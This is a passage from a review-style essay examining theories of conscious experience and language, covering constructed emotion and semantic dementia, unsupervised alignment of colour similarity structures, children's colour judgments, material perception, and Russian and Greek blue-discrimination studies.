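Words can never fully describe experience, though. Fernando and colleagues estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits each second, whereas someone reading silently takes in about four words, or some 190 bits. These figures differ by a factor of more than 50,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude, though the paper says two. People therefore always feel that a description of their experience has left something out, and they mistake this omission for a gap in nature.

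The gap in bandwidth supports this less well than its size suggests. It is the difference between the rate at which a nerve carries information and the rate at which a reader takes it in, and much of what the nerve carries may never reach experience. More importantly, nobody can describe a coastline completely either, yet coastlines don't pose a hard problem. Fernando and colleagues answer this second point by saying that with most things, we are satisfied once our audience has grasped the relevant pattern, but with our own experience we want the audience to have the feeling itself. This answer makes their theory depend much more on the desire to be understood than on bandwidth.

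The communicative theory can therefore be tested against Clark's version. Pain is certain, while a faint smell is uncertain and very hard to put into words. If certainty makes experience seem special, people should find pain more mysterious than the smell, but if the failure to communicate is responsible, they should find the smell at least as mysterious. The communicative theory also predicts that people who care less about being understood will be less impressed by the hard problem.

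Chalmers objects to using such theories to dismiss the hard problem, because he thinks consciousness is real and that explaining our judgments about it neither solves nor dissolves the problem. Fernando and colleagues accept this, and say that explaining people's motives cannot show whether the gap exists. They also disagree with philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who hold that experiencing something as pink is just judging that it is pink. Fernando and colleagues think the judgment leaves out most of the experience. On their account, language explains what people believe about experience and how they reason about it, while the felt quality comes from the sensorimotor regularities described by O'Regan and Noë. This gives language a much smaller role than Taniguchi and colleagues give it, since a new word could change what people say about red without changing how red looks.

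### Emotions as learned categories

According to Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory, a few emotions such as anger, fear, disgust and joy are innate. Each has its own circuit in the brain, and people everywhere express and recognise them in much the same way. Barrett rejects this. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need and adjusts the body in advance. People feel the resulting bodily state as affect, which varies in pleasantness and intensity. Affect becomes an emotion, such as fear or anger, when the brain interprets it with a learned category. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a racing heart, which can be anxiety in a stressful situation and excitement in a happy one.

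People learn the categories from their past bodily sensations and perceptions and from the words others use. A community has to agree which bodily states count as anger, much as it has to agree which objects count as money. Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, trace the comparison to the philosopher John Searle. Maria Gendron and Barrett apply the theory to two people in conversation. Each keeps predicting the other's state from face, voice and movement, and revising the prediction. When one says "you sound angry", the word evokes a concept in the other, and if he agrees on it, they have constructed the emotion together. This requires a shared concept but not matching heart rates. Zhang and Nomura, each with their own colleagues, have simulated this idea using naming games like those of collective predictive coding.

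The theory predicts that someone who loses emotion concepts will stop perceiving separate emotions but will still perceive what is pleasant and unpleasant. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues tested this in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (2014) with three patients, EG, FZ and CP. The patients had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. Their eyesight and general reasoning were relatively intact.

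The patients received photographs of actors who were scowling, pouting, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide, smiling or looking neutral. The researchers asked them to sort the pictures into whatever groups were meaningful to them, so they did not need any emotion words. All but two of the 44 healthy older people who did the same task made at least six piles. EG made three piles, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough". FZ and CP each made four, one for smiles, one for neutral faces and two for everything negative.

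The researchers then gave the task some structure by labelling the piles with numbers, emotion words or example faces. The table gives the percentage of all faces that participants put in a pile dominated by a different negative expression.

| Task | EG | FZ | CP | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sorting | 46.7 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 21.7 |
| Six numbered piles | not given | 33.3 | 34.3 | not given |
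| Piles labelled with emotion words | not given | 27.8 | 31.4 | not given |
| Piles started with example faces | 0 | 19.4 | 17.1 | not given |

The free-sorting percentages give little information beyond the number of piles. Anyone who puts all four negative expressions in one pile will get about 50%, and anyone who makes two negative piles will get at least 33%, however well they see the faces. CP was therefore close to the best possible score for her number of piles. Her difference from the healthy group was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.058, one-tailed), although the published table marks it as significant. The numbered piles are better evidence, because CP used four of them for negative faces and could have kept the expressions apart, but she still mixed up about a third of all the photographs.

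The words did not help much either, and CP asked "What is anger?" as if she had never come across the word. But when given example faces to match, EG made no mistakes and the others did far better than before. FZ and CP also sorted the photographs perfectly by person. The patients could evidently see that a scowl differs from a pout, but they had lost the sense that the difference means something.

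Lindquist and colleagues conclude that people need concepts to perceive emotions. The sorting task cannot settle whether the faces *looked* different to the patients than to other people. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, found a similar split for colour. Patients with semantic dementia could tell subtly different colours apart normally but had trouble grouping them into categories.

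Basic emotion theorists can reply that the patients recognise emotions and only have trouble with labels. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, for instance, took language problems into account when they analysed how people with three kinds of dementia did on tests with emotional faces. The free-sorting task answers this objection well, since it requires no labels. A better objection is that the disease may damage more than concepts. *A tale of two hemispheres* compares ten patients whose brain damage was mainly on the right side with twelve whose damage was mainly on the left. Those with right-sided damage were worse at recognising anger, even after the researchers allowed for differences in face processing and semantic knowledge. This shows that people with the same disease can fail to recognise anger for reasons other than a missing concept, though it does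 not overturn Lindquist's result, since her three patients had mostly left-sided damage.

Some evidence also supports separate emotion systems. Kumfor and colleagues (2013), in *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions*, linked trouble recognising fear to damage in the amygdala and trouble recognising disgust to damage in the insula. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that these areas hold parts of each concept and that the front of the temporal lobe, where their patients had lost tissue, ties the parts together. They acknowledge that this is speculation. But their patients could still tell pleasant from unpleasant, which is awkward for their opponents, some of whom hold that people must recognise a face as fearful before they can recognise it as negative.

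Experiments on healthy people show more directly that concepts have an effect. After saying "anger" aloud 30 times, which makes the word temporarily lose its meaning, participants were slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces matched. This supports the idea that emotion words affect how people perceive faces even when the task does not require those words. But participants in these studies judged other people's faces and did not report on their own fear or anger. The theory's central claim, that concepts shape what an emotion feels like, therefore has less support than its claim about perceiving emotions in others. The theory is meant to explain how feelings divide into kinds, which is a matter of structure, and does not explain why affect feels like anything.

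### One racing heart

Barrett would say that a singer whose heart races as she waits to go on stage feels fear or excitement depending on which category her brain applies. Fear and excitement are a poor test of this because fear is unpleasant and excitement is pleasant, and people can feel that difference without any emotion concepts. Fear and anger would be a better pair, since both are unpleasant and intense. On Barrett's account, if the singer repeated "fear" until it lost its meaning, her stage fright should become harder to distinguish from anger.

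Cleeremans has no reason to expect this, because what the brain learns about itself does not consist of concepts. For him it matters whether her brain has learned to recognise its own response to the racing heart. An experimenter could ask her to guess whether her heart is racing and then bet on her answers. If her bets were no better than chance, his account predicts that she would not consciously feel the racing, however strongly it affected her behaviour and whatever words she knew.

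O'Regan and Noë would ask what she can do about her racing heart. Slow breathing calms it, and stepping back from the curtain may calm it further. In biofeedback training, people watch or listen to a signal from their own body and learn to control it. Fernando and colleagues describe this as creating a new sensorimotor regularity. On O'Regan and Noë's account, a racing heart should feel different to her after this training, even if she still classifies it as fear. Barrett would expect the feeling to change only if the training also changed how the brain categorises or predicts the heartbeat.

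Suppose she learns that someone gave her strong coffee instead of decaf. If dread is one of Clark's middle states, as pain is, she can change her mind about the cause while the dread stays the same. On Barrett's theory, reclassifying her racing heart as an effect of caffeine should turn the dread into jitters. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer ran a similar experiment with adrenaline in 1962. Participants who knew what the injection would do were less inclined to take on the mood of an actor in the room, but later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. According to Fernando and his co-authors, finding the right word for the dread would not change it, but if the singer tried and failed to describe it to a friend, she might well conclude that no science could ever explain it.

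## Comparing people's colour experience through similarity judgments

To test accounts like these on people, researchers have to measure the structure of one person's experience and compare it with another's. Colour works well for this because a screen can show many shades and people can quickly judge how similar two of them look.

### From ratings to distances

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked people online to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from a set of 93. Participants saw two coloured circles on a grey background for a quarter of a second, then rated them from 0 (most similar) to 7 (least similar). The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. That is too many for one sitting, so each person rated at most 162.

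The researchers pooled many people's ratings and used a program to place each colour in a twenty-dimensional space. The program adjusts the positions until the distances between colours match the ratings as closely as possible. It does much the same job as Shepard's 1962 program, but it uses the size of the ratings, not just their order. To avoid fitting noise, the researchers penalised large coordinates, which in effect removes unneeded dimensions. They set the strength of the penalty by checking how well the distances predicted ratings not used in the fitting.

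The distances then fill a table with one row and one column for each colour, and even pairs that nobody rated get an entry. If red and salmon are both close to pink, the program has to place them fairly close to each other. However, the table cannot represent similarities that depend on which colour people see first.

### Matching the colours in advance

Suppose Anna and Ben each have such a table. Researchers usually compare the two with representational similarity analysis. They put the colours in the same order in both tables, so that Anna's distance from red to pink is paired with Ben's, and correlate the two sets of numbers. Neuroscientists use this method widely because it can compare systems that otherwise have little in common, such as two brains whose neurons do not correspond one to one, or a brain and an artificial network.

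But pairing Anna's red with Ben's red assumes that the same patch gives them corresponding experiences, which is what we are trying to find out when we ask whether my red is your red. The patch they both call red might have the place in Ben's structure that orange has in Anna's. The correlation would then be lower than it could be, but we could not tell from the correlation alone that a different pairing of the colours fits better.

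Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, describe four situations that can produce a high correlation. Every item in one brain may correspond to the same item in the other. Most items may correspond while a few change places, so that an apple in one brain matches a peach in the other. The match may hold only for broad groups, so that fruit matches fruit but individual fruits don't correspond. Or every item may match a different one in a regular way, which can happen when the structure is symmetrical, like a circle. Twelve evenly spaced hues would fit just as well if each were matched to the next one round the wheel.

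### Finding the match from the distances

Unsupervised alignment ignores the labels and looks for the pairing under which the two tables agree best. In an example with three colours, Anna's distances are 1 between pink and red, 3 between red and blue, and 4 between pink and blue. Ben's distances are the same, but the researcher does not know which of his colours is which. For each of the six ways to pair his colours with hers, the researcher can add up the squares of the three differences between Anna's distances and Ben's.

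| Ben's colours paired with Anna's pink, red and blue | Total squared difference |
|---|---|
| pink, red, blue | 0 |
| red, pink, blue | 2 |
| blue, red, pink | 8 |
| red, blue, pink | 14 |
| blue, pink, red | 14 |
| pink, blue, red | 18 |

Only one pairing makes the tables agree exactly, so the distances alone are enough to identify all three colours. If every distance were 2, as in Kleiner's case of three equally different colours, all six pairings would score 0 and there would be no way to choose between them.

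With 93 colours the number of pairings has 145 digits, so no computer can try them all. Kawakita and colleagues use a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which replaces the all-or-nothing pairing with a plan for moving sand. Each of Anna's 93 colours starts with an equal share of the sand, and each of Ben's has to end up with an equal share. The plan Γ states how much sand goes from each of her colours to each of his. The method looks for the plan that minimises

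Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between Anna's colours i and j, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between Ben's colours k and l. The squared difference between the two counts heavily if the plan sends a lot of sand from i to k and from j to l, and not at all if it sends none. A good plan therefore sends two colours that are far apart for Anna to two colours that are far apart for Ben. In the three-colour case, a plan that sends all of each colour's sand to one place has a value of two-ninths of the number in the table, so the ranking stays the same.

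This kind of search can settle on a plan that no small change will improve, even though a very different plan would be better. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times from random starting points, varying the strength of an added term that favours spreading the sand out. They kept the plan with the lowest value of the expression above. They brought back the labels only after choosing this plan, to see how well it had matched the colours. The top-1 matching rate is the percentage of colours whose largest share of sand went to the same colour in the other table. For the top-3 and top-5 rates, the same colour only has to receive one of the three or five largest shares.

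Unsupervised alignment is a much stricter test than a correlation. Suppose Ben's table differs slightly from Anna's, with red at a distance of 3.6 from blue and pink at 3.4. When the colours are paired by name, the two tables correlate at 0.92, which most researchers would call excellent agreement. But the squared differences add up to 0.72 with that pairing and 0.32 when pink and red are swapped, so unsupervised alignment would get two of the three colours wrong.

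Takeda and colleagues found something similar in real data when they compared brain recordings from mice viewing 118 natural scenes. They pooled the animals into pairs of groups and tried to match the scenes from the patterns of neural activity. In the primary visual cortex, the top-1 rate averaged 93.6%, against a chance rate of 0.85%. In the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to the cortex, the tables still correlated at about 0.4, but the top-1 rate was only 2.8%. Takeda and colleagues do not present their method as superior to representational similarity analysis, and it would be a poor substitute where two structures are only loosely alike, since a correlation of 0.4 is still evidence that they have something in common.

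### Typical and colour-blind viewers

Kawakita and colleagues analysed ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, nearly all of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness. They had recruited considerably more people, but excluded those who failed attention checks or whose ratings changed too much when they rated the same pairs again. Volunteers who said they were colour-blind also had to read numbers hidden in patterns of coloured dots. The researchers excluded anyone who read too many of the numbers that require typical vision, and anyone who missed too many of those that colour-blind people can read, since these people may have been faking. Together, the checks removed more than half of the 548 volunteers who described themselves as colour-blind.

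The researchers then drew two groups of 128 people at random, made a table for each group and aligned the two tables. They did this 20 times within each population and 20 times between the populations. The matching rates below are averages, but the correlations come from a single example of each comparison.

| Groups compared | Correlation | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
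| Atypical with atypical | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the method did not match a colour with itself, the error was usually small. In 94% of cases, the right colour was among the five most likely candidates out of 93. In a University of Tokyo press release, one of the researchers says that red mapped either to the same red or to a similar reddish colour.

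The match between the two populations was close to chance, probably because the colour-blind participants rated reddish and greenish colours as much alike, while the other participants rated them as very different. Too little data cannot be the explanation, because the same number of ratings was enough to align groups within each population. A correlation of 0.66 does not rule out alignment either. The researchers created artificial tables that all correlated at about 0.7, and found matching rates from near perfect to no better than chance.

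One flaw in this comparison is that the colour-blind participants did a slightly different version of the task, in which the circles appeared in other positions and the scale ran from −4 to +4 with no zero. Since the method compares the sizes of distances, a difference in how people use the scale could lower the match between the two populations without affecting the match within each. This is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, because the structures differ where one would expect them to, given red-green colour blindness. Testing a group of typical viewers on the second version would have shown how much the change in task mattered.

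### Why the results concern groups

Kawakita and colleagues compared groups of people, although the question in the paper's title is about two people. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 colour pairs, less than 4%. The researchers tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128, taking 75 ratings from each person, and only with 128 was every random sample clearly above chance. A group of that size gave 9,600 ratings, or about two for each pair.

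They estimate that a reliable alignment would require more than 4,000 ratings from one person, and they plan to collect complete sets from individuals. People in the original experiment took about 40 minutes to give 324 ratings, so a full set would take over eight hours.

Pooling the ratings also means that two groups from the same population can match even if individuals within it see colours differently. If one typical viewer in four had a quite different colour structure from the rest, each random group of 128 would include about 32 such people, so the two averages would be much the same and the groups would still align. Red-green colour blindness varies from mild to severe, so the colour-blind participants presumably differ considerably in how they see colours, yet groups of them matched at least as well as groups of typical viewers.

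The result does rule out extreme variety. If everybody's colours were arranged differently, the averaged distances would all be nearly equal, as in the three-colour case with no right answer, and the match would be at chance. The result also shows that the average colour structure is asymmetric enough to identify most colours from their relations alone. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that typical people's reds are relationally equivalent, and the evidence for this is good for group averages. Like Taniguchi and colleagues, they treat such a match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. They also note that some language models produce a colour structure that aligns with the human one, but say they do not take this to mean the models are conscious.

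### Children who are still learning the words

If language shapes the structure of colour experience, that structure should change as children learn colour words. A team led by Yusuke Moriguchi looked for this change with a task that needs very little language. Children saw pairs drawn from nine colours and chose one of four answers on a touch panel, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), the participants were Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. Results differed little between those who took part online and those who took part in person.

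The children's colour structures were very similar to the adults', at every age and in both countries. Children's ratings of a few colour pairs differed from adults', but became more like them with age. Moriguchi was surprised by how stable the structure was, given how much children's use and understanding of colour names changes over the same years. Three-year-olds use colour words very differently from adults. When Wagner, Dobkins and Barner asked them to name eleven pieces of coloured card, they consistently extended colour words to neighbouring hues.

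In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) argue that even the small changes may not be real. They simulated each child by picking an adult's ratings at random and adding noise. A simulated three-year-old answered at random 20% of the time and a twelve-year-old 5% of the time, and all the ratings were more variable at younger ages. The simulated children had adult colour structures by design, yet they showed the same changes with age as the real children.

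This happens because random answers on the four-point scale average 2.5. Suppose adults always give a certain pair a 1. A child who agrees with them but presses a button at random one time in five will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5, or 1.3. As children grow more attentive, their average falls towards 1, and it looks as though they have come to see the two colours as less similar.

Bosten and Franklin's criticism fits the team's main finding rather well. If the data look like adult structures plus noise, then learning colour words between the ages of three and twelve made no difference that this experiment could detect. In a published reply, Moriguchi and his colleagues maintained that children's structure is similar to adults'.

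But noise can also hide a difference, and the youngest children's data were the noisiest. Only about half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers. Those who did were probably more attentive than average and may have been ahead in language too. The experiment may therefore provide the least evidence about the children who knew the fewest colour words.

How strongly the result counts against a role for language depends on what language is expected to do. According to collective predictive coding, sharing a word makes colours seem more alike, so a child who calls both pink and red "red" should rate them as more alike than an adult does. Averaging by age could obscure this effect, because children of the same age know different words. A better test would be to ask each child to name the colours as well as compare them, then check whether children rate pairs as more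 alike when they give both colours the same name.

The nine colours were also distinct and clearly visible, and the theory itself implies that a word should hardly affect a clear percept. Any effect ought to be larger for shades near the boundary between two words. The experiment does not test whether children learn colour structure at all. By the age of three they have spent years looking at coloured things, so people who think the structure is innate and people who think infants learn it by looking would both have predicted this outcome. The findings count most strongly against the view that children's growing colour vocabulary substantially reorganises how colours look to them.

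### Materials and the words for them

For other kinds of experience, researchers have compared what people see with what they say. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2024) used 72 computer-generated images of objects. Half looked like soap, rock or squishy toys, and the rest were halfway between two of these, such as an object that could be soap or rock.

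Sixteen people did two tasks with these images. In one, they arranged the images inside a circle on a screen, placing objects closer together the more similar their materials looked. In the other, they described each object in their own words, covering its material, colour, surface texture, mechanical properties such as softness, and optical properties such as translucency. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how far apart any two descriptions were. Each participant therefore had two tables of distances between the objects, one from the visual arrangement and one from the descriptions.

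When the researchers averaged everyone's tables, the one for vision and the one for words correlated at 0.74. In both, the objects formed three broad clusters, one soap-like, one rock-like and one toy-like. But aligning the two tables without labels matched only nine of the 72 images (12.5%) to themselves, where guessing would match one. Most errors confused objects of the same broad kind, and there were more errors among the in-between objects, especially those that were part rock.

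The study also reports results for individuals, which Kawakita and colleagues could not obtain for colour. The correlation between each person's two tables ranged from 0.09 to 0.53, and the alignment matched between one and five images. So even for a single person, descriptions indicated what kind of thing an object looked like, but only rarely which object it was. Liao and colleagues conclude that words do not fully capture the visual nuances of materials.

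Some of the mismatch may be noise. Each person's visual arrangement correlated, on average, at only 0.41 with the average arrangement of the others, and verbal descriptions shouldn't be expected to predict a person's visual arrangement better than other people's visual arrangements do. Measuring the gap properly would require knowing how well two visual arrangements by the same person align. The language model may also have lost some detail when it converted the descriptions into numbers, although a model with richer representations improved the match only slightly.

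People agreed more in their descriptions than in their visual arrangements, with average correlations of 0.57 and 0.41 respectively. This could be because language gives people shared categories for experiences that vary from person to person. It could also be because words are coarser than visual arrangements, since two people who both write "soft" may have different degrees of softness in mind.

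The agreement depended heavily on the materials' names. When the researchers removed the material's name from each description but kept the rest, the correlation between the averaged tables fell from 0.74 to 0.50. People may have arranged the images partly by what they took the objects to be, or the names may just summarise many visible features. We cannot tell which from this experiment, because everyone knew the names while arranging the images.

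Liao and colleagues also found that a network trained on images with captions predicted people's arrangements better than one trained on images alone, with average correlations of 0.35 and 0.29. A constructive account that gives language a role would predict this. But the first network also learned from more data, over two billion captioned images, so the difference may be due to the amount of data rather than the captions.

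### Do the ratings only reflect colour names?

Someone who rates red as closer to pink than to blue may be reporting how the colours look, or may just be relying on the knowledge that pink is a pale red. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments may include knowledge of concepts as well as experience, and that a structure estimated from them only approximates the structure of experience.

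Colour names alone could not easily have produced their results, however. English has eleven basic colour words. If people's ratings depended only on which of these words applied to each colour, and the method matched every word correctly, it could still only match the shades that share a word at random. On average, it would get one shade right for each word. That would give a top-1 rate of 11 out of 93, or about 12%, and a top-5 rate of at most 59%. The actual rates were 51% and 94%. People know finer terms, such as "navy" and "salmon", but they would have had to apply them consistently to circles they saw for a quarter of a second.

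The colour-blind participants provide more evidence. Like everyone in the study, they were native English speakers, and they presumably knew as well as anyone that red and green are very different colours. If they had rated the colours from this knowledge, their ratings should have had a similar structure to the other participants' ratings. Instead, they rated reddish and greenish colours as similar. A sceptic could answer that people can use what they know about red only if they can tell that they are looking at red. But that would mean that what people see still limits their ratings, even if what they know also influences them.

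Moriguchi's team can point out that the children's ratings hardly changed, while their use of colour names changed considerably. If the ratings simply reflected the names, they should have changed too.

Bosten and Franklin raise the opposite worry, that the ratings reflect processes too basic to count as experience. Models based only on early visual signals can account well for the structure of people's colour ratings, and development at any stage from the cones in the eye to the cortex could change how similar two colours seem. They argue that a similarity task therefore cannot isolate anything specific to qualia. The ratings could still be useful for studying phenomenal structure, since early signals may be what gives experience its structure. But in that case the findings favour the rival account that explains colour structure by fixed physiology, and leave less for learning and language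 to explain.

The agreement among Kawakita's participants does not show which of these explanations is right, because the typical viewers had the same kind of eyes and the same native language. Researchers could use the same method to test the explanations by aligning groups whose languages divide up the colours differently. A match as good as the one between two groups of English speakers would suggest that the structure does not depend much on the words. If the match were worse, and the errors clustered around colours that only one of the languages distinguishes, language would be the more likely explanation, provided that both groups used the same screens and rating scale.

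## Colour perception with different colour words or none

Russian speakers have no single everyday word for blue and must call light blue *goluboj* and dark blue *sinij*. Greek speakers must likewise choose between *ghalazio* and *ble*. English speakers can say "light blue" or "navy", but they can also call both "blue". If colour words change how colours look, a light and a dark blue should look more different to a Russian speaker than to an English speaker. If words only help people sort colours and report on them, a Russian speaker may respond faster to the pair even though the two blues look no more different to her than to an English speaker. Most experiments measure speed, accuracy or brain activity rather than how colours look, so interpreting their results depends heavily on how the task lets people use the colour names they know.

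### Russian blues

In older studies, people judged two colours more alike, and confused them more often in memory, if their language gave both the same name. The psychologist Steven Pinker found this banal, because people can use the names to do the tasks. When asked which two of three similar colour chips go together, they may pick the two with the same name if they have no better reason to choose. When asked to remember a chip, they can remember its name as well as its colour.

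In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) used a task with a right answer and almost nothing to remember. People saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower two was identical to it. All three squares stayed on the screen until they answered. The squares came from a series of 20 blues running from light to dark, and the lower two were either two or four steps apart. Afterwards each person sorted the 20 blues into light and dark, which showed where that person placed the boundary.

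The team tested 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers in the Boston area and analysed the results of 21 from each group. Everyone did the task three times: on its own, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering which four squares of a grid were black. Rehearsing digits occupies the inner speech that someone would need to name the blues, while remembering the grid is equally difficult but leaves inner speech free. The table gives the average response times, in milliseconds, for the harder pairs, which were two steps apart.

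| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different Russian names (p = 0.018), a little over half a standard deviation of the differences between people. Neither group showed an advantage for pairs four steps apart. The English speakers drew the line between light and dark blue in nearly the same place as the Russian speakers, so they knew the distinction. Winawer and colleagues think the groups differ in that Russian speakers cannot avoid making this distinction.

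Rehearsing digits removed the advantage, but the grid task did not. Rehearsing a number for a minute should not undo years of training, so the result favours the naming game's version of collective predictive coding, in which the current word matters, over the published equations. Winawer and colleagues likewise conclude that Russian has not permanently changed its speakers' visual systems. They leave open whether the names feed back into visual processing or affect only the choice of which key to press.

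Their accuracy data do not fit well with the idea that the colours looked more different. With no second task, Russian speakers got 87% of the harder pairs right when the two blues were on opposite sides of the boundary and 93% when they were on the same side. Winawer and colleagues argue that people were not simply trading accuracy for speed, since accuracy hardly differed between the digit and grid conditions while speed did. But Russian speakers made more mistakes when the blues were on opposite sides, and they should have made fewer if those blues looked more different to them.

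### The attempt to find the effect again

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suspected that the advantage was related to lightness. Two dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background than two light blues with the same difference in luminance. If the Russian speakers were slow on dark pairs, and dark pairs made up much of the same-side condition, responses in that condition would be slow for reasons unrelated to colour names. Winawer's team had also collected only about 12 cross-boundary trials per person for the harder pairs, and 24 in the whole same-side condition.

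Martinovic and her co-authors showed each pair 40 times to 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls at the University of Aberdeen. The Russian speakers were no faster across the boundary, and did not differ from the controls in this respect (p = 0.28). In a second experiment, 20 Russian speakers in Moscow were also no faster across the boundary, averaging 567 milliseconds there and 568 overall.

Neither experiment exactly repeated Winawer's. The Aberdeen monitor could not show five of the 20 blues, most of the Russian speakers there had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, and only 11 of the 18 controls had English as their first language. Everyone also responded much faster than in Boston, and Martinovic and colleagues dropped responses slower than 1.5 seconds, whereas Winawer's cut-off was three seconds. If colour names help only when people hesitate, the shorter cut-off would remove some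 of the trials in which names help.

The Moscow group also did the task with blues and greens. The abstract reports an advantage across that boundary, but it comes from comparing whole distributions of response times. The statistical model that allows for some pairs being easier than others shows no advantage (p = 0.81). On balance, this weakens the case against Winawer. Blue and green have different names in both Russian and English, and a set-up that cannot detect an advantage at that boundary may not be able to detect one for Russian blues either.

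A bigger problem for the lightness explanation is that it does not account for the effect of rehearsing digits. In Boston, the same people saw the same pairs in all three conditions, so if people responded slowly to dark blues, they should have been slower on same-side pairs in every condition. But when Russian speakers rehearsed digits, they took 161 milliseconds longer on pairs that crossed the boundary and 28 milliseconds less on same-side pairs. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the digit condition, which provides Winawer's best evidence. Their results are still a good reason to doubt that Russian speakers generally see or respond to these blues differently.

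Naming did differ in one way, as the Russian speakers switched from *sinij* to *goluboj* over a narrower range of shades than the controls did from dark to light blue. But the Russian boundary was less firm than one might expect between two basic colour words. It moved when the Moscow group saw more light blues than dark ones, or the reverse, while their boundary between light blue and green did not.

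### Brain responses in the first quarter of a second

In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) showed Greek and English speakers a stream of coloured circles and asked them to respond only to the occasional square, which gave them no reason to name the colours. Most of the circles in a run were the same shade, such as dark blue, with an occasional light blue one. About 150 to 240 milliseconds after a rare colour appears, electrodes at the back of the head pick up a slightly more negative voltage than when the same colour is common. Researchers call this difference the visual mismatch negativity and have often taken it as a sign that the brain has automatically detected a change.

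Greek speakers showed a larger response to a change in the shade of blue than to a change in the shade of green. English speakers showed no such difference with the same colours. Many researchers took this as the best evidence that colour words affect perception itself, and *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* uses it to check a simulation of Russian blues.

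The effect may have been very small, however. In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) calculate that it accounts for 11% of the relevant variance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 27%. They repeated the experiment in Smolensk with the original colours and 27 Russian speakers. Blue changes produced no larger response than green changes, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The response did depend on lightness. A rare light circle among dark ones produced a clear response in both blue and green, while a rare dark circle among light ones produced hardly any.

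Martinovic and her co-authors attribute this to adaptation, in which neurons respond less to a contrast that has just been repeated many times. In a further experiment with 25 people, they alternated reds and greens. A mismatch response appeared when both hue and luminance contrast changed, but not when only hue changed, even though "red" and "green" name very different colours.

In another experiment, they predicted that English speakers would respond more to light and dark versions of warm colours, because pink and red have different names, as do yellow and brown, whereas light and dark green are both called green. They found no such effect in 36 people. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the participants did not reliably give the light and dark warm colours different names. When they named the colours afterwards, only 22% called the "red" one red. Only 31% called the "brown"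 one brown, and another 31% called it green.

Adaptation to contrast also cannot explain why Greek speakers differed from English speakers in 2009, since both groups saw the same circles. Either the difference was due to chance, which is possible given the wide confidence interval, or the groups differed in some other way. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* reports that Clifford and colleagues suggested the English speakers were paying more attention to the stimuli. It also counts only three studies of this kind whose results could not be explained by problems with the stimuli, and notes that they disagree. The Smolensk experiment had no English-speaking group, and its evidence against an effect is moderate. Even so, a small effect that did not appear in a close repetition is weak evidence that colour words affect perception.

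### Noticing a triangle

Words might also affect whether someone sees a thing at all. In the attentional blink, people who have spotted one target in a rapid series often miss a second one that follows within about half a second. In *Native language promotes access to visual consciousness*, Maier and Abdel Rahman (2018) used this effect to test 28 Greek speakers, 29 German speakers and 46 Russian speakers. Greek and Russian have separate basic words for light and dark blue, while German, like English, has one word for both.

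Each series had 13 shapes, shown for 41 milliseconds each with short gaps between them. People looked for a grey semicircle and then a coloured triangle on a circle. Either the triangle or the circle was light and the other was dark, and they were both blue, both green, or one blue and one green. At the end, people reported which way the triangle pointed and how clearly they had seen it. Greek speakers noticed 81% of triangles that came well after the semicircle and 62% of those that came soon after.

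The Greek speakers also caught more blue triangles than green ones, as did the Russian speakers. The German speakers caught about as many of each. Maier and Abdel Rahman had planned for a small effect. They aimed for about 30 Greek speakers because a simulation with 25 had given an 82% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.15, or roughly three and a half percentage points at these hit rates.

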